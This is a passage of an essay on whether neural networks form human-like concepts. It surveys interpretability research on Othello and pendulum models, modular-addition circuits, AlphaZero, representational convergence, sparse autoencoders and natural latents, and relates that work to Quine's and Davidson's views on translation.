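They also tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three language models current in 2025. Each received a planet's position at 450 moments and the strength of the force at ten of them, with no hint that the ten values were forces. Most of their estimates for the other moments were poor. Their training data presumably included a great deal about Newton's law, so they seem to have failed to use a concept rather than lacked it.

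### Unfamiliar groupings and variables

Vafa and colleagues found a strange category in networks that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. The networks almost always chose legal moves. But when the researchers trained one to fill in the board, it often produced a wrong board that allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. It seems to have grouped positions by which moves a player could make next. People can define this grouping, but they would be unlikely to start with it when describing a position.

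Such networks also hold other information about the board. One that had learned the game could learn to tell which colour had more tiles with 96 per cent accuracy, compared with 75 per cent for an untrained network of the same design.

In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) started from video instead of coordinates or moves. Each frame was a list of 49,152 numbers recording the colours of a 128 by 128 grid of points, somewhat like the feature-mapper's list. One of the nine systems they studied was a double pendulum, in which one arm swings from the end of another. Physicists describe its state with four quantities: the angle of each arm and how fast each angle is changing.

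The researchers trained a network to predict the next video frames and estimated that it needed 4.7 independent quantities, which they considered close enough to four (Columbia Engineering, 2022). A second network compressed the description of each moment into four numbers. Two of these loosely matched the angles of the arms. The researchers compared the other two with speeds, energies and various combinations, but found no good match. "We don't yet understand the mathematical language it is speaking," Chen said.

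Another result from the same study makes the four variables seem less alien. A small extra network, trained on labelled examples, could estimate the familiar quantities from them, with errors of about 10 degrees for each angle and rougher estimates of speed. Similarly, a hiker could give her position by how far she is north-east and south-east of a village. Neither number matches "north" or "east", but anyone can convert between the two systems, and nobody would think she had a different concept of place.

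The program also found different variables every time the researchers restarted it, although the number of variables stayed the same. A particular set is therefore partly an accident of training. *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024) describes a later system that found variables that change smoothly, as angles do, instead of jumping as the earlier ones did, but they were still not the standard quantities.

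The pendulum system may be the closest of these to a system without OBJECT, because its four numbers describe the whole scene and none of them has to stand for an arm. But it learned only to predict the motion of one pendulum. Nothing suggests that it could recombine parts of its description to represent, say, one arm swinging alone, so by Evans's generality constraint it may have no concepts at all.

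### Adding with waves

Small networks that do arithmetic are much easier to understand completely. In modular addition, numbers go round in a circle, as hours do on a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to add on a circle of 113 numbers, showing it 30 per cent of the possible sums. At first it memorised those sums and failed on the others. Much later in training, it began to get nearly all of the others right.

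The researchers found that the network adds numbers by turning them into angles, as we can on a clock. Each hour on a clock takes up 30 degrees, so to add 10 and 3, we can turn the hand from 12 through 300 degrees and then another 90. That makes 390 degrees, a full turn plus 30, which leaves the hand at 1 o'clock. The network stores each number's angle as the heights of two waves, a sine and a cosine. It combines the waves to get the angle of the sum, then scores every possible answer, giving the highest score to the one whose angle matches.

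On one circle, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, so a small error could lead to the wrong choice. The network therefore uses five circles, each with the numbers in a different order. Two numbers that are neighbours on one circle are usually far apart on another, and only the right answer scores highest on all five. Performance fell to chance when Nanda and colleagues deleted the waves for these circles, and improved slightly when they deleted all the other waves instead. Later work, such as *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), treats the use of circles as established.

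Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that a small change in design can change how a network adds. They called the method above the Clock and the new one the Pizza. A Pizza network also puts the numbers on a circle, but it then finds the midpoint between the two it is adding. On a twelve-hour clock, 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 10 and 6 all add up to 4. The midpoints of the first two pairs lie towards 2, and the midpoint of the third lies towards 8, directly opposite, so all three are on the line that joins 2 and 8. Each possible answer has its own line, and the network picks the answer whose line is nearest to the midpoint.

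This method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, but the sums are 8 and 10. The networks compensate by using several circles. When the researchers left one Pizza network with a single circle, it got 33 per cent of sums right, compared with 91 per cent with three circles. Other networks used both methods at once, or something more complicated.

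Later researchers disagree that the methods are fundamentally different. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks both follow the same strategy, in which each wave narrows down the possible answers and together they leave one. The strategy is an approximate version of working out that a number below 91 must be 10 because it leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by showing that the shape a Pizza network uses is a flattened version of a more general one. So the number of methods depends on how finely we describe them, as the number of conceptual schemes did for Davidson.

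Most children learn to add by counting, and know that 5 is more than 4. These networks received each number as an arbitrary symbol, and on a circle no number is the largest, so they can add without the concept MORE, which seems central to human thought about number. But the mathematics they use instead is familiar, and the researchers could recognise it because they already knew about sines and cosines.

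### Chess concepts that people can learn

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. According to Nanda and colleagues, McGrath and others found in a 2021 study that it still picked up many human chess concepts early in training and then reinvented human opening theory.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts encoded in AlphaZero that chess players lacked. They developed a way to extract such concepts from the network and chose positions that illustrated them. Four top grandmasters studied the material and became better at solving the positions. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may contain chess knowledge that no human had, but that people can learn it.

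The grandmasters did more than someone who calls a thing "gloobish" whenever a red light flashes, because they had to find the moves themselves. But the study had only four players, and it is hard to separate learning a new concept from getting used to a certain kind of position. Teaching people some of AlphaZero's concepts also can't rule out that it has others they are unable to learn. And the grandmasters already knew about pieces, squares and threats. They probably learned a new way to combine or extend those ideas, so the study doesn't show that people could acquire a core concept they had never had.

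### Are networks converging?

If networks with different designs and training data ended up with the same categories, this would be some evidence that the categories come from the world, or from what thinking requires. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), by Huh and colleagues, argues that something like this is happening, with networks' internal representations becoming more alike as the networks grow and learn from more varied data and tasks, even if one learns from pictures and another from text. The paper proposes that this happens because pictures and text both reflect one underlying reality, and the networks are approaching the same statistical model of it.

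Researchers compare two networks by the distances between their representations, because the networks store information in different ways and can't be compared number by number. Suppose we give a thousand photographs to an image network and their captions to a language model. For a photograph of a cat on a sofa, we list the ten other photographs that the image network represents most similarly, and the ten other captions that the language model represents most similarly to the cat's caption. If seven of those captions belong to photographs on the first list, the score is 0.7. We then average the scores over the whole set. Two unrelated networks would score about 0.01 by chance.

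*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", but adds that researchers don't agree on what the networks are converging *to*. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), however, Gröger and colleagues argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that some of the measured similarity may reflect a growing number of possible chance correlations rather than a shared picture of reality.

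*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that more capable networks are more alike in how they relate items to one another, both across a whole collection and among close neighbours. But this trend weakens as the test for matching distances becomes stricter. For example, two networks might both place cats nearer to dogs than to doors, but differ in how much nearer. The pattern was the same for networks trained on video and text.

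Most of this research concerns networks that process pictures or language. Systems that predict the effects of actions are closer to agents, but *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly explored convergence in them.

Even perfect agreement about distances wouldn't show that two systems have the same concepts. The feature-mapper and a robot with the concept OBJECT would each represent two moments as similar if a red ball was in nearly the same place in both. They could score highly on the test even though the feature-mapper can't represent a ball as a lasting thing. *The Concept of Representation in ML* makes a related objection, which philosophers call the disjunction problem. If an internal state occurs when a cat is present, and also when a fox passes on a dark night, we can't tell from correlations alone whether it means CAT and sometimes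 occurs by mistake, or means CAT OR FOX. Goodman's example raises the same difficulty, because a network that sorted emeralds by GREEN and one that sorted them by GRUE would agree about every emerald in today's data.

### The influence of human data

If all language models had the concept OBJECT, that would be poor evidence that thinking requires it, because the models learn from overlapping collections of human writing. Similarly, when two students give the same unusual answer in an exam, their agreement is good evidence that the answer is right if they worked separately, but not if they learned from the same notes.

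A network that learns only from pictures is more independent, but not completely. People usually point cameras at objects and try to fit the whole object in the frame. Agreement between an image network and a language model could therefore come partly from the habits of the people who produced the data for both. The networks also tend to have similar designs, and the orbit experiments show how much design can matter.

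Humans also influence AI systems' concepts by choosing their tasks. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) suggests that convergence depends mainly on how varied and comprehensive a network's tasks are. If so, systems that do many of the tasks people want done may come to share categories suited to those tasks. That would give us no reason to expect the same categories in an agent with very different goals.

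AlphaZero's rediscovery of human chess concepts is better evidence of convergence, because the system was trained on no human games. But its designers gave it the rules, with the pieces and squares already distinct, so the result is evidence only about concepts within chess. The imagined agents that learn in a world of solid bodies, or in one where things merge and split, would be a better test for the concept OBJECT.

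### What would show that a concept is missing

Researchers often look for a concept with a *probe*, a simple formula fitted to a network's internal activity to test whether some quantity can be recovered from it. If the probe fails, the network may still represent the quantity in a form too complicated for the formula, or the researchers may be looking for the wrong thing. In an Othello example described by Vafa and colleagues, probes gave different results depending on whether researchers described the tiles as black and white or by whose turn it was. Someone who searched only for BLACK TILE might not notice that a network represented MY TILE. Both Vafa and colleagues and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their own methods require investigators to specify in advance what they are looking for.

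A successful probe can mislead too. It shows that the information is there, but the network may never use it.

Better evidence that a system lacks a concept would be that it is in exactly the same internal state in two situations the concept distinguishes. It then can't treat them differently, now or later, unless it gets new information. The feature-mapper ends up in the same state whether two identical balls bounce or slip past each other, and a Pizza network with one circle does so whether it adds 1 and 7 or 2 and 8. One such case isn't enough, because a person with the concept OBJECT could miss the difference by blinking. We would need to find the same failure to distinguish situations wherever the concept should make a difference, including when the system had all the information it needed.

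A full account of how the system succeeds would also help. Nanda and colleagues could delete every wave outside the five circles without harming the network's performance. Any other method therefore contributes little, which is good reason to say that the network doesn't add by counting. Researchers are far from having such a complete account of a large language model.

For larger systems, researchers can use behaviour, as Vafa and colleagues did, by teaching a new task in which the concept would help and seeing how the system generalises. Vafa and colleagues also tested a simple program that did recover Newton's law, which showed that the task was possible. Liu and colleagues later found that using arbitrary symbols for positions had caused some of the larger system's difficulty. A test for OBJECT would need similar checks. If a robot couldn't learn to return to the ball it touched first,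 researchers would have to check that it could see the balls well enough, remember for long enough and gain something by succeeding. They should also try several ways of teaching it. If it still failed, but easily learned equally complicated tasks about places and features, a missing concept would be the best explanation, though a later experimenter might still find a way to teach it the task.

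## Translating between a machine's internal representations and human concepts

Quine's linguist can only watch speakers and ask them questions, but a researcher studying a neural network can also read every number inside it, change any of them, and run it again from the same starting point. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this access to that of a biologist who knows every reaction in every cell of a body. If Chomsky was right that facts about the brain could favour one translation over another, such access should help settle which concepts a network has. But the numbers have no labels, so the researcher still has to work out what they stand for.

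Even a system that speaks good English is worth looking inside, because it may not share our concepts. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) use Quine's "gavagai" example to argue that fluent language doesn't show that people and machines understand each other. They think a shared conceptual structure should convince us instead. They mention an image classifier that learned to apply the word "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf photographs. They also describe a young child who sees someone pour the same amount of liquid into a tall glass and a wide one, and still thinks the tall glass holds more. The child may find it hard to agree with an adult about a fair share of juice because she lacks the adult's concept of volume.

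These mistakes are easier to find than the ones Quine described. His rival translations fit everything a speaker would ever do, whereas a photograph of a wolf on grass would reveal the classifier's mistake. Rane and colleagues also say they want communication that is "functionally equivalent" to communication between people, and behaviour alone could show whether we had achieved that. But nobody can run every test, and looking inside the classifier might reveal its mistake about wolves before anyone thought to test a photograph like that.

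### Reading and altering a network

Suppose researchers want to know whether some of the activity in a robot's network represents the cat. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt three conditions from work by Jacqueline Harding:

- The activity must carry information about the cat. Researchers test this with a probe, the simple formula for recovering a quantity from a network's activity.
- The network must use the information. If researchers erase it, the robot should get worse at staying near the cat.
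- The activity must be able to misrepresent. If researchers copy it from a scene with the cat into a scene without it, the robot should be more likely to act as if the cat were there.

Erasing and copying are *interventions*, deliberate changes to a network's internal state. They can show that a network uses some information, which a probe can't.

To use these methods, researchers must already have a concept to look for. Many hope that a *sparse autoencoder* will instead find the network's own categories. Single artificial neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train the autoencoder, a second network, to separate them. Its first half turns the original network's activity at one moment into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Its second half is trained to rebuild the original activity from that list. Researchers call each position in the list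 a feature. To find out what a feature means, they collect the texts that make it active and describe what the texts have in common, or ask a language model to do so.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained a typical autoencoder on the language model GPT-2. It had 16,384 features and used only 64 at a time.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that anyone who uses this method assumes that a network's categories are inactive most of the time and combine by simple addition. The method also produces results where there is little to find. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which autoencoders found features with plausible descriptions in language models that had random weights and so had learned nothing.

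### Maps that do the network's work

Interventions can also test a hypothesis about the steps a network takes. Suppose a sentence says that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and the network has to supply "Juana". It might first work out whether the giver was named first or second, and then choose the other name.

To test this, researchers need a map, which is a rule for reading the intermediate step from the network's activity and writing a different value back in. They take the value from a sentence in which the first person named is the giver and write it into the network's activity as it processes the sentence about the mango. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now answer "Kristi".

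Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this test is worthless if the map can be as complicated as we like, because any algorithm that does a task correctly will then pass the test for any network that does the task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs could be listed one by one, as sentences can, and that the algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers in order. It also assumes that every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart, and that for each possible answer, every layer has some state that would produce it.

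If the network's activity identifies the whole sentence, a complicated map can do the algorithm's computation itself by recovering the sentence, working out the algorithm's answer, and putting the network into a state that produces that answer.

This also happens in practice. Using complicated maps, Sutter and colleagues perfectly matched the algorithm about givers to language models with random weights, which can't do the task.

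Quine's proxy functions rely on a similar freedom, changing what every word refers to and adjusting the predicates to compensate. But the complicated maps often failed on new sentences, which a proxy function never does. A map that Sutter and colleagues trained on sentences with one set of names did badly on sentences with another set. Testing on new cases can therefore show that a map has only memorised its examples.

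Another remedy is to allow only linear maps, which calculate each new number by adding up fixed multiples of the network's own numbers. The theorem doesn't apply to these. In the largest model tested, linear maps became more successful during training roughly as the model learned the task, which suggests that they were detecting something real. Sutter and colleagues agree, but admit that they can't turn this evidence into a formal justification. There is also growing evidence that networks store some information in ways that no linear map can read. Researchers who allow only linear maps may therefore miss a concept, although allowing any map would let them find whatever they looked for.

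### Eighty-five circuits for one task

Even under much stricter rules, one network can have many explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network on the rule for a staircase light that has a switch at each end and is on when exactly one switch is up. The network had only two inner layers of three neurons each, so they could try every possible way of removing parts of it.

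They found 85 *circuits*, parts of the network that did the task perfectly on their own. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a simple logical step, such as AND or OR, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms and looking for places in the network that could be running them. Both algorithms passed the intervention test perfectly, and there were 159 ways to fit them to the network.

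The choice between such explanations can affect which concepts we attribute to the network. We can work out whether the light is on by checking that at least one switch is up and that they aren't both up. We can also check whether the first switch is up without the second, or the second without the first. Only the first method has AT LEAST ONE as a step.

Some of this variety is harmless. A network may contain several circuits that can each do the task, just as an aircraft may have three instruments that each measure its height, and a full description would mention all of them. But hundreds of interpretations of the *same* circuit are harder to accept together. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a trained network contains a single true explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers should try to match. If they are right, the tests that Méloux and colleagues used aren't strict enough to identify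 it.

As the networks' inner layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. But networks that learned several rules at once had fewer interpretations than those that learned only one, although the effect levelled off after four rules. This gives some hope that an agent that uses the same neurons for many tasks would be easier to interpret. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks are very unlike language models, but say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large networks has to show why.

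They also ask whether we need a single explanation. Physicists use two standard formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in terms of different basic quantities but make the same predictions. A researcher who only wants to predict or control a network could likewise accept several explanations of it. Someone who asks whether the network has a certain concept can't do so unless all the good explanations give the same answer.

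### Features that don't come back

If sparse autoencoders found a network's own categories, two trained on the same network should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with autoencoders that saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting values. They paired the features of two autoencoders as closely as possible and counted a pair as shared if its members were similar enough. The autoencoders shared 42 per cent of their features when trained on Pythia 160M, a small language model, but only 30 per cent when trained on Llama 3 8B, the largest model tested. Among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in any one appeared in none of the others.

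Many of the features that didn't recur still made sense. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and that description predicted its activity very well. Its closest partner in the other autoencoder responded to fragments of words, often foreign ones. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder is a useful way to divide up a network's activity but doesn't give a complete list of the features the network uses. Features recurred more often in smaller autoencoders and in ones trained for longer, so the figures also depend on the autoencoder's size and training.

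Gerasimov and colleagues, who trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, offer a less discouraging explanation. By a slightly looser standard of similarity, the average feature recurred in about three-quarters of the other autoencoders, and most features recurred in either nearly all of them or hardly any. The unstable ones tended to respond to superficial patterns, such as particular strings of letters. Removing them harmed GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable features, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones.

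Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of the network's possible states in every autoencoder, but each autoencoder divided that region differently. As with the pendulum's variables, two sets of numbers that don't match can still describe the same thing. So part of the instability may come from how the autoencoders describe the network rather than from what the network represents.

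Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) show in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that two autoencoders can perform similarly even when few of their features match. They compared autoencoders trained on small samples of a network's activity with one trained on a hundred times as much data as the smallest. The small ones were often nearly as good at rebuilding the activity. Yet in one comparison, only 2 per cent of the features closely matched, rising to 29 per cent when the smaller autoencoder had ten times as much data.

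Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the features must match if there is enough data and training goes well. But their proof assumes that the best possible autoencoders all have the same set of features. Someone who doubts that a network has one correct set of categories won't accept that assumption.

### Translating between machines without a dictionary

The results so far concern how to choose between several translations that seem to fit. In another study, the structure of two systems was enough, with very little help, to determine a good translation between them.

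A *text embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a passage of text. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists, but two embedding models' lists for the same passage may have nothing obvious in common. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that translates between different models' lists without being given two lists for the same passage. This is like translating between two unknown languages using a library in each, with no books in common and no view of the outside world.

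The researchers trained a translating network on one model's lists for a million passages and the other model's lists for a million different passages. A second network, trained to distinguish translated lists from real ones, had to be unable to tell them apart. Translating a list into the other model's form and back had to return the original, and the lists had to stay about as similar to one another as they were before translation.

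To test a translation, Jha and colleagues looked for the real list closest to it among 8,192 candidates. The closest list belonged to the right passage between 82 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the models. Some pairs of models had lists so similar that no translation was needed, but the method worked for other pairs too. For one of these, it matched the right passage 99 per cent of the time, while comparing the untranslated lists was no better than guessing.

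The researchers had trained the translators on questions from internet users and answers from Wikipedia. Most translators also did well on tweets, but many did badly on medical records, and one found the right record only 1 per cent of the time. Training was also unreliable, so the researchers trained each translator several times and kept the best version.

The success suggests that relations between meanings are irregular enough to rule out most ways of matching them up. If they were symmetrical, there would be several equally good translations, just as someone could read an unlabelled map of a symmetrical island the right way round or in mirror image. But the method shows only how two machines' lists correspond, not what the lists are about. The models had also all learned from human writing, so the result is weak evidence about an agent that learned only by acting, even if networks' representations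 are converging more generally.

### When one agent's variables are a function of another's

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove that a translation must exist under certain conditions. They consider two agents that assign the same probabilities to everything they observe, but may explain their observations with different hidden variables. One agent's variable is a *function* of the other's if the value of the second always determines the value of the first.

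Suppose Alice and Bob are watching crates of balls. Half the crates contain only red balls and half contain only blue ones, in random sizes. One ball rolls out of a hatch on the left of each crate, and another out of a hatch on the right. Alice explains what she sees by the crate's colour, which meets two conditions:

- *Redundancy*: either ball alone is enough to reveal the crate's colour.
- *Mediation*: once someone knows the crate's colour, seeing one ball tells her nothing more about the other.

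Bob thinks instead about which factory filled the crate. Factories 1 and 2 use red balls, and factories 3 and 4 use blue ones. His variable satisfies mediation, because someone who knows the factory learns nothing about one ball by looking at the other. It doesn't satisfy redundancy, because nobody can tell from a ball whether a red crate came from factory 1 or factory 2.

The theorem implies that if Alice's variable satisfies redundancy and Bob's satisfies mediation, then hers is a function of his. To see why, suppose Bob knew which factory the crate came from but still couldn't tell the crate's colour. The left ball could then be red or blue, and the right ball would have to match it, since either ball reveals the crate's colour. So Bob could learn something about the right ball from the left one that he didn't already know from the factory. That contradicts mediation, so the factory must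 determine the colour.

A variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. The crate's colour is one, so Alice is guaranteed to be able to compute it from the variables of any agent that makes the same predictions and whose variables explain the connection between the two balls. Bob has no such guarantee for his factory numbers, which nobody can work out from Alice's colours. Wentworth and Lorell show that the theorem holds approximately when its conditions hold approximately. They also show that, without further assumptions, no more general conditions would guarantee a translation.

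A small change to the example shows how translation can fail. Suppose nine out of ten balls in each crate now have that crate's main colour, and one ball still comes out of each hatch. Alice still thinks of crates as mostly red or mostly blue. Bob, who has no concept of a kind of crate, thinks the left ball's colour is random and the right ball has the same colour 82 per cent of the time.

| Colours of the two balls | Alice's prediction | Bob's prediction |
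|---|---|---|
| Both red | 41% | 41% |
| Both blue | 41% | 41% |
| One of each | 18% | 18% |

Alice and Bob make identical predictions, but the colour of the left ball doesn't determine which kind of crate it came from, so Alice's variable is not a function of Bob's. Her variable fails redundancy because a single ball no longer reveals the kind of crate. If a hundred balls came out of each hatch, either hundred would almost certainly reveal it, and the guarantee would nearly hold again.

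Many ordinary things come close to meeting both conditions. We can recognise a cat from its front half or its back half, and the fact that it is a cat explains much of the connection between the two. So we have some reason to expect that agents that predict the same world will have variables from which we could work out where the cats are. But such an agent may still lack the concept CAT, just as the feature-mapper lacks OBJECT even though its list determines where the red ball is.

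The theorem also applies only to agents that agree in their predictions. The household robot and its owners disagree about where Maxi will look, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Davidson's interpreter similarly has to find a good deal of agreement before she can start.

### What looking inside can settle

By altering a network, researchers can rule out explanations that its ordinary behaviour leaves open. If erasing a step changes nothing, any explanation in which the network relies on that step is probably wrong. Quine could accept this and say that the network's response to an intervention still needs interpreting, just as its ordinary behaviour does.

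No such question can rule out the alternative readings that Quine's proxy functions produce. Suppose all the evidence supports reading some internal state as "the ball is red". Someone else could read it as "the ball's proxy is the proxy of a red thing". The two readings are true in exactly the same circumstances, so every probe, erasure and transplant supports them equally. Testing on new scenes won't distinguish them either, although it did expose the maps that had memorised names.

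A critic can answer that light travels to the robot's camera from the ball and not from its proxy, or appeal to Lewis's idea that some properties are more natural than others. Both are good reasons to prefer the ordinary reading, but they apply equally to a person's word "ball". A follower of Quine will resist them in both cases, and looking inside the robot does little to settle the dispute.

Comparing an agent's internal states can do more to show that a concept is missing than that one is present. The feature-mapper is in the same state whether two identical balls bounce or slip past each other. The maps in Sutter and colleagues' theorem are one-to-one, so none of them can split that state into two to represent the difference. An investigator can therefore discover that the feature-mapper lacks the distinction without choosing a translation first.

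This method may rarely work on language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that an untrained transformer, the usual design for these models, almost certainly keeps any two inputs distinct in every layer, if we ignore rounding. They think this is roughly true of trained models too. If so, two different sentences will leave the model in different states whatever concepts it has, and researchers have to ask whether it *uses* the difference. To answer that, they again need a map, which must be too simple to perform the network's computation itself.

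### Alien concepts and new words

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define *alien concepts* as machine concepts that can't effectively be translated into human terms. This definition excludes concepts that people lack now but could learn with effort or a good explanation, such as the unfamiliar ideas that grandmasters picked up from AlphaZero.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that neural networks have few or no alien concepts that are vital to their behaviour. On the strong version of this view, people could understand everything important to a network's behaviour, at least if the explanations have a suitable level of complexity. On the weak version, this is true only of most of its behaviour. They acknowledge that they offer no argument for either version. They point out that explaining networks to people can't succeed if even the weak version is false, but this is a reason to hope that version is true,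 not evidence for it.

They compare the conjecture to the fact that any general-purpose computer can, in principle, run any program that another can. This comparison gives the conjecture only limited support, because a patient person with enough paper could carry out every calculation in a network by hand, and get all its answers, without understanding any of them. For the conjecture to hold, there must also be an explanation short and clear enough for her to follow.

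The conjecture is hard to test with current methods. A feature that an autoencoder finds but nobody can describe may be an alien concept or just an artifact of the autoencoder. Researchers could retrain the autoencoder several times to see whether the feature comes back, and then check whether removing it affects what the network does. If the feature kept returning, removing it had a large effect, and every attempt to describe it failed, that would be evidence against the conjecture, though someone might still find the right description later.

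People might be able to use a machine's concept before they can describe it. One approach, called bridging, pairs the machine's concept with a human one that plays a similar role. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) instead proposes coining a new word for the machine's concept. It also suggests coining words for human concepts that machines lack. The researchers teach a language model a new word by showing it examples of responses that fit the word and adjusting only the numbers that represent the word. One of their words let them control the length of the model's responses, and another made the responses more varied.

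People already have the concepts of length and variety, so these trials show how to give a machine a word for a human concept, not that people can learn an alien one. In a second paper that year, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt and colleagues asked models to explain what the new words meant. They checked each explanation by giving it to a model in place of the new word and seeing whether it had the same effect. Some explanations contained what they call machine-only synonyms, words that seem to people unrelated to the concept but affect the model much as the new word does. A researcher who read such an explanation as ordinary English would misunderstand it, even though it worked on the model.
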